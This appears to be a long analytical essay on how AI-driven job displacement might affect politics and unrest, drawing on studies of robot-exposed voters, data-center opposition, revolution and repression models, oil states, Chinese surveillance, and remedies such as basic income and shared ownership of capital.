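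Experiments can separate the effect of information about automation from the traits of people who already worry about it. In an experiment by Baobao Zhang, telling people about the risk did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Karen Jeffrey found in 2020 that such information increased support for redistribution only when it came with political rhetoric that presented redistribution as the remedy for growing inequality. People may need someone to connect the problem to a solution, as McCarthy and Zald's theory of skilled organizers would suggest. Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos concluded in *Automation anxiety, fairness perceptions, and redistribution* (2024) that how people respond to the prospect of losing work depends on their past experiences. If so, an average effect near zero could hide a strong reaction among some people.

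Trade barriers win support more easily. Dani Rodrik and Rafael Di Tella gave Americans a news story about a factory closing and varied the reason for it. Support for import protection rose when the reason was new technology, although imports had nothing to do with the closure. It rose more when the reason was a move abroad. Only the version about bad management increased support for compensating the workers. So the reason people hear for a layoff can change the remedy they ask for, even when the workers' losses are identical.

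Outside experiments, Nicole Wu found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration, but had the same views as others about spending on technology. Gallego and Kurer suggest three reasons why workers blame the wrong cause. Blaming foreigners is more comfortable than accepting that a machine does one's job better. Politicians offer speeches and policies against trade and migration, but hardly any against software. Automation also tends to be gradual, whereas a trade deal or a refugee crisis is a visible event.

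Many people do blame machines when asked directly, which is a problem for this account. In a 2014 poll cited by Frey and colleagues, 35 percent of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 who were able to work named technology as a reason they weren't working, while 32 percent named jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 American adults, 58 percent said there should be a limit on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Voters may have had no party to support on this issue, since most parties that mentioned digital technology in their manifestos at that time proposed to adopt it faster.

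AI fits the three reasons less well than robots did. It is in the news every day, some employers publicly blame it for layoffs, and the people who build it have predicted large job losses. Wilkins notes in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going away, full stop". Altman has since said that such pessimism is probably wrong in the long run. A worker who wants to blame AI for a layoff can now point to a well-known product and a well-known executive.

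### Studies of AI

The first studies of AI and voting have found results similar to those for robots. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?*, a 2025 preprint, compared AI patents with the tasks people do at work in 26 European countries. Workers whose tasks overlapped more with the patents were more likely to support the radical right. A statistical breakdown suggested that this was because they blamed migration and trusted politicians less. If later studies confirm the result, the radical right could gain support among office workers as well as its traditional working-class base.

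But nearly all of the interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so few of those workers could have lost a job to the kind of AI that people now worry about. The study may have measured an effect of earlier software, or of something else that the exposed occupations have in common. Blaming migration is also correlated with both exposure and radical-right voting, but this doesn't establish that exposure leads people to blame migration or that blaming migration leads them to vote for the radical right.

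*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, and the rest mainly for the work itself, the people or the status. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

People who work for the money had the most negative view of AI's effect on politics, and were the most supportive of redistribution and the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But among people who work for other reasons, expecting AI to harm their industry was associated with a steeper rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". Jacobs thinks this may help explain why welfare payments haven't stopped displaced workers from turning to populists, since payments replace lost wages but not colleagues or pride. However,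 the survey shows a correlation at one point in time, and pessimistic people may expect the worst of both AI and politics.

Armin Granulo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that avoid this problem. They first used a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. People who held that view were less satisfied with democracy. The researchers then showed about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States a description of AI as either replacing or creating jobs. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI's future.

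The experiments compare a gloomy story with a cheerful one, so the cheerful story may account for part of the difference. They also measure how people felt shortly after reading. Still, the second result goes against the usual expectation that fear of job loss will lead people to protest. It is closer to the survey of unemployed Poles, in which people who put more blame on powerful groups were less willing to act.

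### Fear of losing work

Americans are as pessimistic as Europeans. Wilkins cites a survey in which seven in ten people in the United States thought AI would make it harder to find work. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Americans who earn less than $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. It also cites the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who says that what technology has done over the past twenty years makes many Americans doubt they will be among the winners.

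These fears are far more widespread than the damage so far, which is clearest in the hiring of young people. An NBC News poll in March 2026 partly fits that pattern. Among people aged 18 to 34, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones by 44 percentage points, while men over 50 were slightly positive overall. But the gap was almost as wide, at 41 points, among women under 50, many of whom are well past the age at which hiring has fallen. Young people also have other reasons to dislike AI, such as its effects on their schoolwork and social lives.

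Fear of losing jobs can be enough to cause strikes, since workers can only strike while they still have jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, in part to get limits on how studios use AI, and won some. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days over pay and automation. In both cases, a strong union acted while nearly all its members could still disrupt their industry by stopping work. Many of the workers most exposed to AI, such as junior programmers and customer service agents, have no union. Wilkins reports that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their employer's AI. Sabotage doesn't require organization as a strike does, but secret acts can't put much public pressure on a government.

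### Data centers and elections

The most organized opposition to AI in the United States concerns data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Residents object to higher electricity prices, heavy use of water and strain on the power grid, and often to having had no say in the decision. By March 2025, the monitoring project Data Center Watch had counted 142 local groups in 24 states, and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion. Politicians of both parties had sided with the residents.

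Few of these complaints are about employment. A data center employs few people once it is running, which weakens the usual argument that a new industrial site brings jobs, but neighbors would have much the same complaints even if AI never replaced any workers. Their campaigns also have advantages that displaced workers lack. Neighbors live close together, they know which council will vote and when, and a single vote can stop the project. People who lose jobs to software may live all over the country, and no one holds a vote on whether their employer may use it.

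This anger has reached elections. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about power bills in which data centers were an issue. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political committee that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic, a rival AI company, gave $20 million to a group that favors more regulation.

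The money shows that companies expected the election to affect AI regulation, but not that displaced workers voted on the issue. A candidate who criticizes data centers usually also has positions on prices, immigration and the president, so a victory is poor evidence that voters were reacting to AI. Studies like Frey and colleagues' can estimate AI's effect on votes by comparing places with more and less exposure to it, but they need detailed local data on who uses AI at work, and AI is less tied to particular places than car plants are.

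### Two attacks in April 2026

On April 6, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center in his district. A note at the door read "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. According to the federal complaint, he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside. Investigators said he had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

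No court had ruled on the allegations when they became public in April. If they are accurate, one attack was about a building and the other about the survival of humanity, so neither was about unemployment. Even generous payments to displaced workers would not have addressed the second grievance, because they would not reassure someone who expects everyone to die.

Two attacks are too few to establish a trend, and attackers are rarely typical of the people who share their opinions. Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, and most groups that oppose data centers or warn about extinction work through hearings, lawsuits and peaceful protest. The attacks do show that political violence against AI targets can happen without mass unemployment or an organization. The riots and rebellions studied in most research on inequality, by contrast, depend on other people joining in.

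### Harm without a culprit

In the same month as the attacks, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, published the most developed theory of how AI might lead to political violence. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) summarizes his article.

Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances into three areas. The first is economic and includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the local costs of data centers. The second is political power and includes governments' failure to regulate AI or their use of it for surveillance and war. The third is personal and includes loneliness, lost identity and direct harm to someone or their family. AI can create a new grievance, make an old one worse, or give scattered grievances a common target.

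An "accountability gap" connects the three areas. When an algorithm denies a benefit or software replaces a worker, the decision is spread across programmers, managers and officials, and nobody seems to have made it. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people's anger then moves to whoever or whatever visibly represents the system. He also describes a "tempo problem", in which AI changes faster than courts, regulators and retraining programs can respond. People may come to think that they have no legitimate way to object, a belief he considers the most consistent precondition for violence.

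Other evidence partly supports the idea that blame shifts to other targets. Workers exposed to robots in Europe and America have turned against trade and migrants, neither of which had much to do with the robots, but they mostly expressed this by voting. Blount's laboratory games also suggest an opposite effect, in which people are more resigned and less violent when they have no one to blame for a harm. Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that a named target is one of the main things that distinguish mobilization from discontent. If so, the accountability gap could reduce violence overall while directing what remains at the wrong targets.

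The April attacks are poor examples of the gap. A councillor who supports a data center is openly accountable for that choice, and the head of an AI company is about as responsible for its products as anyone could be. The attacks look like ordinary political grievances against identifiable people. The best example would be a displaced worker who attacks a stand-in because he can't find out who decided to replace him, but such cases are so far mostly hypothetical.

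Veilleux-Lepage says his article doesn't test a hypothesis against representative data or predict how much violence there will be or when. It draws on historical comparisons and a few early cases, mostly from North America, Britain and western Europe. Because almost everyone with a grievance stays peaceful, he describes grievance as necessary for violence but not sufficient. That answers the objection that his theory predicts far too many attacks. But if hundreds of millions of people have a grievance, it can't help much to explain why two of them acted.

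He also warns against treating critics of AI as potential extremists, which could convince them that peaceful objection is pointless. As a remedy, he proposes making someone clearly answerable for what AI systems do. This would be worth doing for the sake of people wrongly denied a benefit or a job, even if it had no effect on violence.

### What people are protesting about

Actual job losses to AI explain little of the visible unrest over it so far. The strikers still had jobs, and the campaigners against data centers mostly object to how the centers would affect them as residents. Of the two attacks, one was allegedly over a data center and the other over the risk of human extinction. Fear of job losses explains much of the public's dislike of AI and some of its distrust of democracy, but in the experiments this fear made people less inclined to take part in politics.

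The robot studies give reason to doubt that job displacement will show up first as protest. Robots reduced employment and wages, and the clearest political response was a shift of a few percentage points in how people voted, often on other issues. A count of marches and riots would have missed it. A similar response could be going unnoticed now among young graduates who can't find a first job. They don't appear in layoff announcements or strike figures, and if they blame migrants, the government or themselves, a poll about AI won't measure their discontent either.

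## What permanent mass displacement might change

Robot adoption shifted votes by a few percentage points in countries where most adults still had jobs. No society has permanently lost most of its paid work, so nobody has seen how people would react. Models and historical analogies can help, but what they imply depends on whether the job loss is permanent and whether people keep their income.

Experts disagree on how much work AI will take over. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a broad group who expect AI to replace workers without overturning civilization. Some expect only partial automation, while others expect an economy in which people take part only as owners and consumers.

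The hope of being hired again gives laid-off workers a reason for caution, and permanent displacement would remove it. Workers would also gradually lose their union contacts and professional identity. But they might learn to stop wanting work, as the villagers of Marienthal learned to want less.

Retirees are one large group that has left work permanently and kept an income. Most Americans over 65 have no job, many of them live mainly on public payments, and they vote at higher rates than younger people. So a population without work can still be politically active and influential. But retirees planned to stop working, believe they earned their pensions, and are supported by younger people who still work. The closest cases to a permanent loss of both work and income are towns whose only mine or factory closed, but people could leave those towns for places with jobs.

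### The revolution model after automation

In the model of revolution described earlier, the rich are a share $\delta$ of the population with a share $\theta$ of income, and a revolt destroys a share $\mu$ of output. If collecting taxes wastes nothing, the flat tax that just prevents a revolt is

$$\tau = \frac{\theta - \mu}{\theta - \delta}$$

In the base example ($\delta$ = 0.2, $\theta$ = 0.6 and $\mu$ = 0.5), this tax was 25 percent. If automation raises the rich's share of income to 90 percent and leaves total output unchanged, each poor person's earnings fall from 50 to 12.5, and the tax has to rise to 57 percent.

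As before, the rich have to give up the whole increase, so each poor person still ends up with 62.5 after taxes and payments.

Automation could also change how much a revolt would destroy. A government with automated police and weapons might fight for longer and do more damage before it fell. Owners might lock or delete the software that runs their factories, while landowners had no similar way to disable their fields. But the damage could be smaller than in the past. Earlier revolutions lost output partly because skilled people fled or stopped cooperating, and an automated economy would not have this problem if the new government could get control of the machines.

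| Share of output a revolt would destroy | Tax that prevents a revolt | Income of each poor person | Income of each rich person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 57% | 62.5 | 250 |
| 70% | 29% | 37.5 | 350 |
| 90% | 0% | 12.5 | 450 |

Workers have lost the same wages in every row, so they have the same grievance. In the first row, the rich have to share everything equally. In the last, the poor would no longer gain from a revolt, so the rich concede nothing and the poor live on a quarter of what they used to earn. Neither country has riots, so counting riots would not reveal the difference between them.

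These figures assume that taxes waste nothing. If taxes waste as much as the book assumes, poor voters would choose a tax of 87.5 percent, which would still leave each of them with only about 51. They could get 62.5 from a revolution that destroyed half of output, so neither payments nor votes would prevent one, and the rich could only use force. This version is probably too pessimistic, because high taxes waste income partly by discouraging people from working, and that would hardly matter if machines did the work.

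Timing could matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose everyone expects automated policing to make revolt hopeless from next year on. If the poor revolt now, each gets 62.5 a year, or 625 over ten years. If they don't, the rich can offer at most an equal share of this year's output because, as before, the poor would have no reason to believe a promise of later payments. Each poor person would then get 100 now and 12.5 in every later year, or 212.5 over ten years. The most dangerous period could come just before automated policing works, provided that people see it coming and can organize in time.

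### When force is cheaper than sharing

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, built a newer model that no longer treats workers as a single player. Each worker gets an imprecise signal of how strong the government is and decides alone whether to join a revolt. Joining costs her the wage, and if enough others join, she gets a reward that grows with the owners' income. The chance that the government survives works out as

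$$\frac{1}{\beta}\times\frac{\text{labor's share of income}}{\text{owners' share of income}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how rewarding a successful revolt is. Automation lowers the first share and raises the second, so it makes a revolt more likely to succeed. No single firm takes this into account when it buys a machine. Firms therefore automate more than owners as a group would like.

A government that served the owners and had no policy tool except regulating technology would hold automation below the level that maximizes output. Some rulers may have reasoned this way. Acemoglu and colleagues retell the story that the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying "you must let me feed my poor commons". Elizabeth I is supposed to have turned down William Lee's knitting machine for a similar reason.

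The government in the model can also tax and redistribute, or repress. It redistributes through public services that rebels lose, so these services deter rebellion as wages do. As wages disappear, the government needs ever larger transfers to deter rebellion, while repression costs a fixed share of output however much work machines do.

The table shows how this changes the owners' choice when total output is 100. Two values come from one of the paper's charts ($\beta$ = 4, and workers who value public services at three times their cost). The other assumptions are that repression costs a fifth of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt.

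| Labor's share of income | Best tax for owners if they redistribute | Chance that the government survives | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 37.5% | 94% | 23 | 19 |
| 30% | 44% | 54% | 21 | 48 |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19 | 76 |

In the first row, the tax leaves owners with 25 of their 40 and a 94 percent chance of keeping it. Repression leaves them with 20 and a 95 percent chance of keeping it. Sharing is slightly better for them. By the last row, repression is worth four times as much.

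The same logic applies to a democracy. At these costs, the owners of a fully automated economy would prefer a coup to any elected government that taxed them at more than 24 percent. The average rich country already collects about a third of its GDP in taxes. Technology that creates new tasks for people doesn't change how sharing compares with using force.

The last row also shows a weakness in the model, since workers still overthrow the government 62 percent of the time when it spends half of all output on services for them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the reward for a successful revolt is always too large for redistribution to remove the threat, but that repression removes nearly all of it. In the older model, a large enough transfer prevents revolt entirely. The real effect of redistribution is probably somewhere in between, which would make repression less attractive than the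 table suggests. The newer model also treats all owners as one actor and ignores the possibility that police officers might refuse to shoot.

History doesn't clearly favor either repression or compensation. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Mexico's government used repression when miners feared that machines would replace them. The American authorities looked for ways to compensate miners in the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil combined the two strategies during land protests in the 1990s. The reasoning that automation makes repression more attractive to owners seems fairly solid, but it is still unknown whether the effect is large enough to decide what governments do.

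### Losing leverage without losing a fight

In both models, workers' power comes from the threat of revolt. Two works from 2025 argue that ordinary people also have power because governments and companies need them, and that AI could remove that power without any confrontation.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states and companies will get no return on investing in people if AI does the work more cheaply. Today, a state that lives on taxes from productive people earns more when it builds schools, roads and honest courts, and a company that needs skilled staff has to pay and treat them well. With AI doing the work, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have less reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the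 average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. It would be a warning sign if other governments began to depend on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments also depend on people as soldiers and officials, and that AI could weaken this dependence. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and they can refuse an order or let a crowd through. Automated forces would obey as long as the government kept control of them. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft and apply laws that few citizens could understand. On this view, payments to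 citizens could make the problem worse, because governments would have one less reason to answer to people who live on state support instead of paying taxes.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that power would go to the people who control AI, at least for a while, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that those people may eventually lose control too.

Both arguments are about incentives, which governments don't always follow. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners and severely disabled people who will never pay much tax again. They do so because these people can vote, have relatives who vote, and arouse sympathy. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but think incentives outweigh it in the long run.

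The argument is also much stronger for complete than for partial automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled with a tenth of tasks left for people, those who did them could have enormous power. For example, a strike by the last electricians able to repair data centers would be hard to ignore, though such workers might use their power only for their own benefit.

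### Would votes, wealth and divided elites protect people?

People who lose their jobs can still vote. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models what a majority of workers would choose, and finds that they would tax capital more heavily than labor to pay for a partial basic income. Politicians have already begun to discuss such questions, though mass displacement has not occurred. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examines the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, distinguishes politicians who want to compensate people for losses from those who want to retrain them.

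Votes would protect displaced workers only while elections decided who governs. Rau and Stokes's research on democratic erosion suggests that elections become less certain to do so as inequality grows, and in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, owners turn against democracy because voters would tax them. Drago and Laine think that democracy is probably necessary to escape the problem they describe. The reply is therefore strongest in countries with long-established courts and parties, and is little help in predicting how people in autocracies would fare.

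Another reply is that AI would make everyone's needs cheap to meet. Giving each person 50 takes half of output if output is 100 per person, but only 5 percent if output grows tenfold. An elite might well pay 5 percent to avoid trouble, or out of decency. This is a strong reason to doubt that there would be mass poverty, but a weaker reason to doubt that there would be unrest. In the older model, making everyone richer by the same proportion doesn't change the incentive to revolt, because the prize grows too. People may also compare themselves with the new rich instead of with their grandparents, and some goods, such as land in a pleasant place, would stay scarce. An elite that can afford to be generous may also have no reason to be, as some oil states show.

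Owners might also fail to act together, because their interests differ. A supermarket chain needs customers with money, while a company that sells AI to armies does not. Some wealthy people already favor higher taxes on themselves, and before the 2025 Davos summit 100 millionaires signed an open letter that described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". A divided elite is more likely to make concessions, because one faction can seek popular support against another. But division can also lead to unrest. Bitter conflict between political camps was the best predictor of instability in the forecasting model by Goldstone and colleagues, and Turchin expects frustrated members of the elite to lead revolts.

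Displaced lawyers, programmers and managers would have savings, contacts and experience running organizations, advantages that most unemployed people have lacked. But they would lose the power to strike when they lost their jobs, so they would be strongest before the layoffs. Displacement might also never reach a majority at once. If 3 percent of workers lost their careers each year, the other 97 percent could hope each time to be spared, and those displaced first might be demoralized by the time the rest were ready to join them.

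### What oil states suggest

In some countries the government already gets most of its income from something other than its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* compares two of them, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, drawing on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were very poor around 1970, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

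Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers built welfare states only when that threat was credible. Oman had fought a serious rebellion in its south until the mid-1970s. The revolution model predicts this pattern, with the two countries in different rows of the first table. The pattern supports the worry that people who could not threaten an automated state would get little from it.

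The Arab uprisings of 2011 tested whether payments keep people quiet. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia announced packages worth around $130 billion, including housing, unemployment benefits and 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry. Oman, where protests had already begun, promised 50,000 jobs. No Gulf monarchy fell. But in Bahrain, mass protests began days after the king promised each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650, and ended only after security forces cleared the streets and Saudi-led troops arrived. Bahrain has less oil money per person than its richest neighbors, and many of its protesters belonged to a Shia majority that felt excluded from power, a grievance that money seems to have done little to ease.

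It is impossible to say how much of the calm elsewhere came from the money, because the same governments also arrested critics and banned demonstrations, and some of their citizens may have been content with monarchy anyway. But these rulers offered jobs as well as cash. Rulers who could have sent everyone a check have long preferred to give people an office, a title and a salary they could lose. In Kuwait, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and most employed citizens work for the government, often in posts that exist mainly to employ them.

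Norway is the hopeful case. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen in 2025, and its democracy is among the healthiest in the world. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue has similar effects, countries would benefit from having strong institutions before the money arrives.

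Oil states are an imperfect analogy. They still need people to run the government and the army, so their rulers are less independent than those of a fully automated state would be. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers like Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop a workforce. Drago and Laine expect AI to provide no such reason. They also doubt that a ruler who starts paying people under threat of revolt will keep paying once better surveillance has removed the threat.

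### Surveillance and protest so far

The best evidence on AI and repression comes from China before ChatGPT's release. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local unrest to police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police bought more of the software and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area.

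It was difficult to test whether facial-recognition software reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects how readily people protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places where police already had more of the software. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use of the technology and not just from local wealth or modernity.

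This is good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, but the unrest data come from news reports, and places that became better at watching crowds may also have become better at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They found that police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which bears on the argument about soldiers and officials.

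In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that any system that predicts dissent needs a cutoff for whom to flag. In a city of one million people, 1,000 of whom would organize a protest, a system that classifies 99 percent of people correctly would flag 990 of the organizers and 9,990 people who had no such plans. Punishing everyone flagged creates new enemies, but raising the cutoff lets more organizers go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China's government has alternated between tightening control and abruptly loosening it because of this tradeoff.

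Repression can also lead people to hide their views. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that the more they do so, the less an AI system can learn from what they say. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese internet users who avoid censorship with puns, homophones and new code words. Kuran made a similar point about human observers in 1989, when he explained why governments fail to see revolutions coming.

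More capable AI would reduce these problems but not remove them. It may recognize the puns, and governments can use phone locations to identify who attended a march, whatever those people write online. For now, control depends on people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that China's government relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and police stations, and that controlling the internet has not given it full control over what happens offline. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns despite years of investment in surveillance. Police tracked down some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

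So far, surveillance seems to have made protest rarer but not pointless, which would put China in the middle rows of the first table. The last row is untested because no government has yet replaced most of its police and soldiers with machines.

### Income without work

Even if a government replaced everyone's wages in full, people might still lose their sense of purpose. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes worried that a society that had solved scarcity would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this passage to AI. The survey by Jacobs gives some idea of how many people would feel this loss.

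Jacobs asked workers in four countries what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. The offers started at 60 percent of current salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points. A slight majority would leave for 80 percent, and about three-quarters for 100 percent, but a fifth refused even 120 percent. The share who refused was similar among low, middle and high earners. It reached 29 percent in India, where Jacobs surveyed people only online.

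Workers who valued their job mainly for status were the most willing to leave. Half of them would go for 70 percent of their salary, while it would take 90 percent to persuade half of those who cared most about the work itself. The status-driven workers may have wanted the freedom to look for status elsewhere, since 55 percent of them planned to start a business or find another job. Of those who worked mainly for the money, 79 percent would choose leisure or travel.

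This makes the survey less reassuring. The respondents imagined quitting while other jobs still existed. If AI had taken those jobs, the status-driven workers would have none to go to. Resigning also feels very different from learning that nobody wants your work, even if the payment is the same. But people may overestimate how much they would miss their jobs, and workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were willing to leave for less money.

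How people responded to permanent job loss would depend heavily on how many others had lost their jobs too. Status is relative, so being out of work is humiliating mainly where most people have jobs. If nobody worked, people could compete for standing in sport, art, religion or local politics, as aristocrats and retirees have done. But almost every plausible route to full automation passes through a stage in which only some adults have lost their careers. A society in which a third had lost theirs, and the other two-thirds paid for them and resented it, might be less stable than one in which nobody had a career.

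A lack of purpose does not by itself lead to revolt, and most people who lack purpose probably become unhappy in private. But their lack of purpose helps any movement that offers members a role, a uniform or an enemy, as the Nazi paramilitaries did for unemployed men. Even if only one in a hundred of those who refused to give up their work felt drawn to such a movement, that would be nearly 300,000 people in the United States.

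### Which remedies would keep the peace?

Most proposals for dealing with mass displacement aim to reduce poverty or inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many of them by that standard but does not consider unrest. A policy can do well at reducing poverty or inequality but badly at preventing unrest, or the reverse.

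A basic income would protect people from destitution and reach everyone quickly, but a government could cut it in any budget. Cuts to existing support are among the better-documented causes of protest, so a basic income would be safest if people expected it to last. Growiec and colleagues favor linking it to income from capital and funding it with taxes on capital, so that it grows as machines take a larger share of output. That would also make payments less likely to fall further behind the incomes of the rich every year. But an unconditional payment wouldn't deter revolt as a wage does, unless recipients thought a revolt would destroy the economy that funds it.

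Shared ownership of capital, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital, deals better with both problems. If the rich transferred a third of their assets to everyone else, their share of income in the automated economy would fall from 90 to 60 percent, the same as in the original example. People with property also have a reason to defend the existing order, and governments usually find it harder to confiscate shares than to cut a benefit. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. After Governor Bill Walker roughly halved it in 2016, his popularity fell, and his successor won office promising to restore it.

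But people can sell what they own. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. A fund that nobody can sell avoids this, though it leaves the government in control of the money again. Many countries would also have little to share. Growiec and colleagues point out that where foreigners own the AI, its profits leave the country, and the effect on inequality at home is the same whether they go to foreigners or to autonomous machines.

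A job guarantee would provide more of what paid work provides, including a daily routine, colleagues and an income that a person could lose by going to prison. It has the most direct evidence of any remedy that it can reduce violence, but that evidence comes from poor rural districts in India where the work was useful. If machines could do every task better, participants would know that their work wasn't needed. Kuwait's experience suggests that people will accept such jobs if the pay and title are good. People could also fight over the jobs, as they did over government posts in Bangladesh. The jobs wouldn't restore much leverage to workers, since a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need the work.

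Slower adoption acts on the displacement itself, but taxes on profits would probably not slow it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why, using a model in which firms automate too much. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it automates 10 jobs, 120 if it automates 20, and 110 if it automates 30. A 50 percent tax on profits leaves it with 50, 60 or 55, so it still automates 20. A basic income doesn't change the firm's choice either. A levy of 3 for each automated job, however, reduces the original profits to 70, 60 and 20, so the firm stops at 10. O'Neill and colleagues would go further and give up economic growth as the goal that drives AI development.

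A slower transition would let many people retire instead of losing their jobs, and would give young people time to change their plans. But if AI could cure diseases or end poverty, slowing down would also prolong a great deal of suffering, and a country that slowed down alone might lose business to others. A delay could make things worse if governments used the time to buy surveillance equipment. The main political advantage of a slower transition is that employers would need workers for a few more years, so workers would keep their power to strike. They could use that time to win a share of the capital, which would be worth more to them later than a promise of payments they could no longer enforce.
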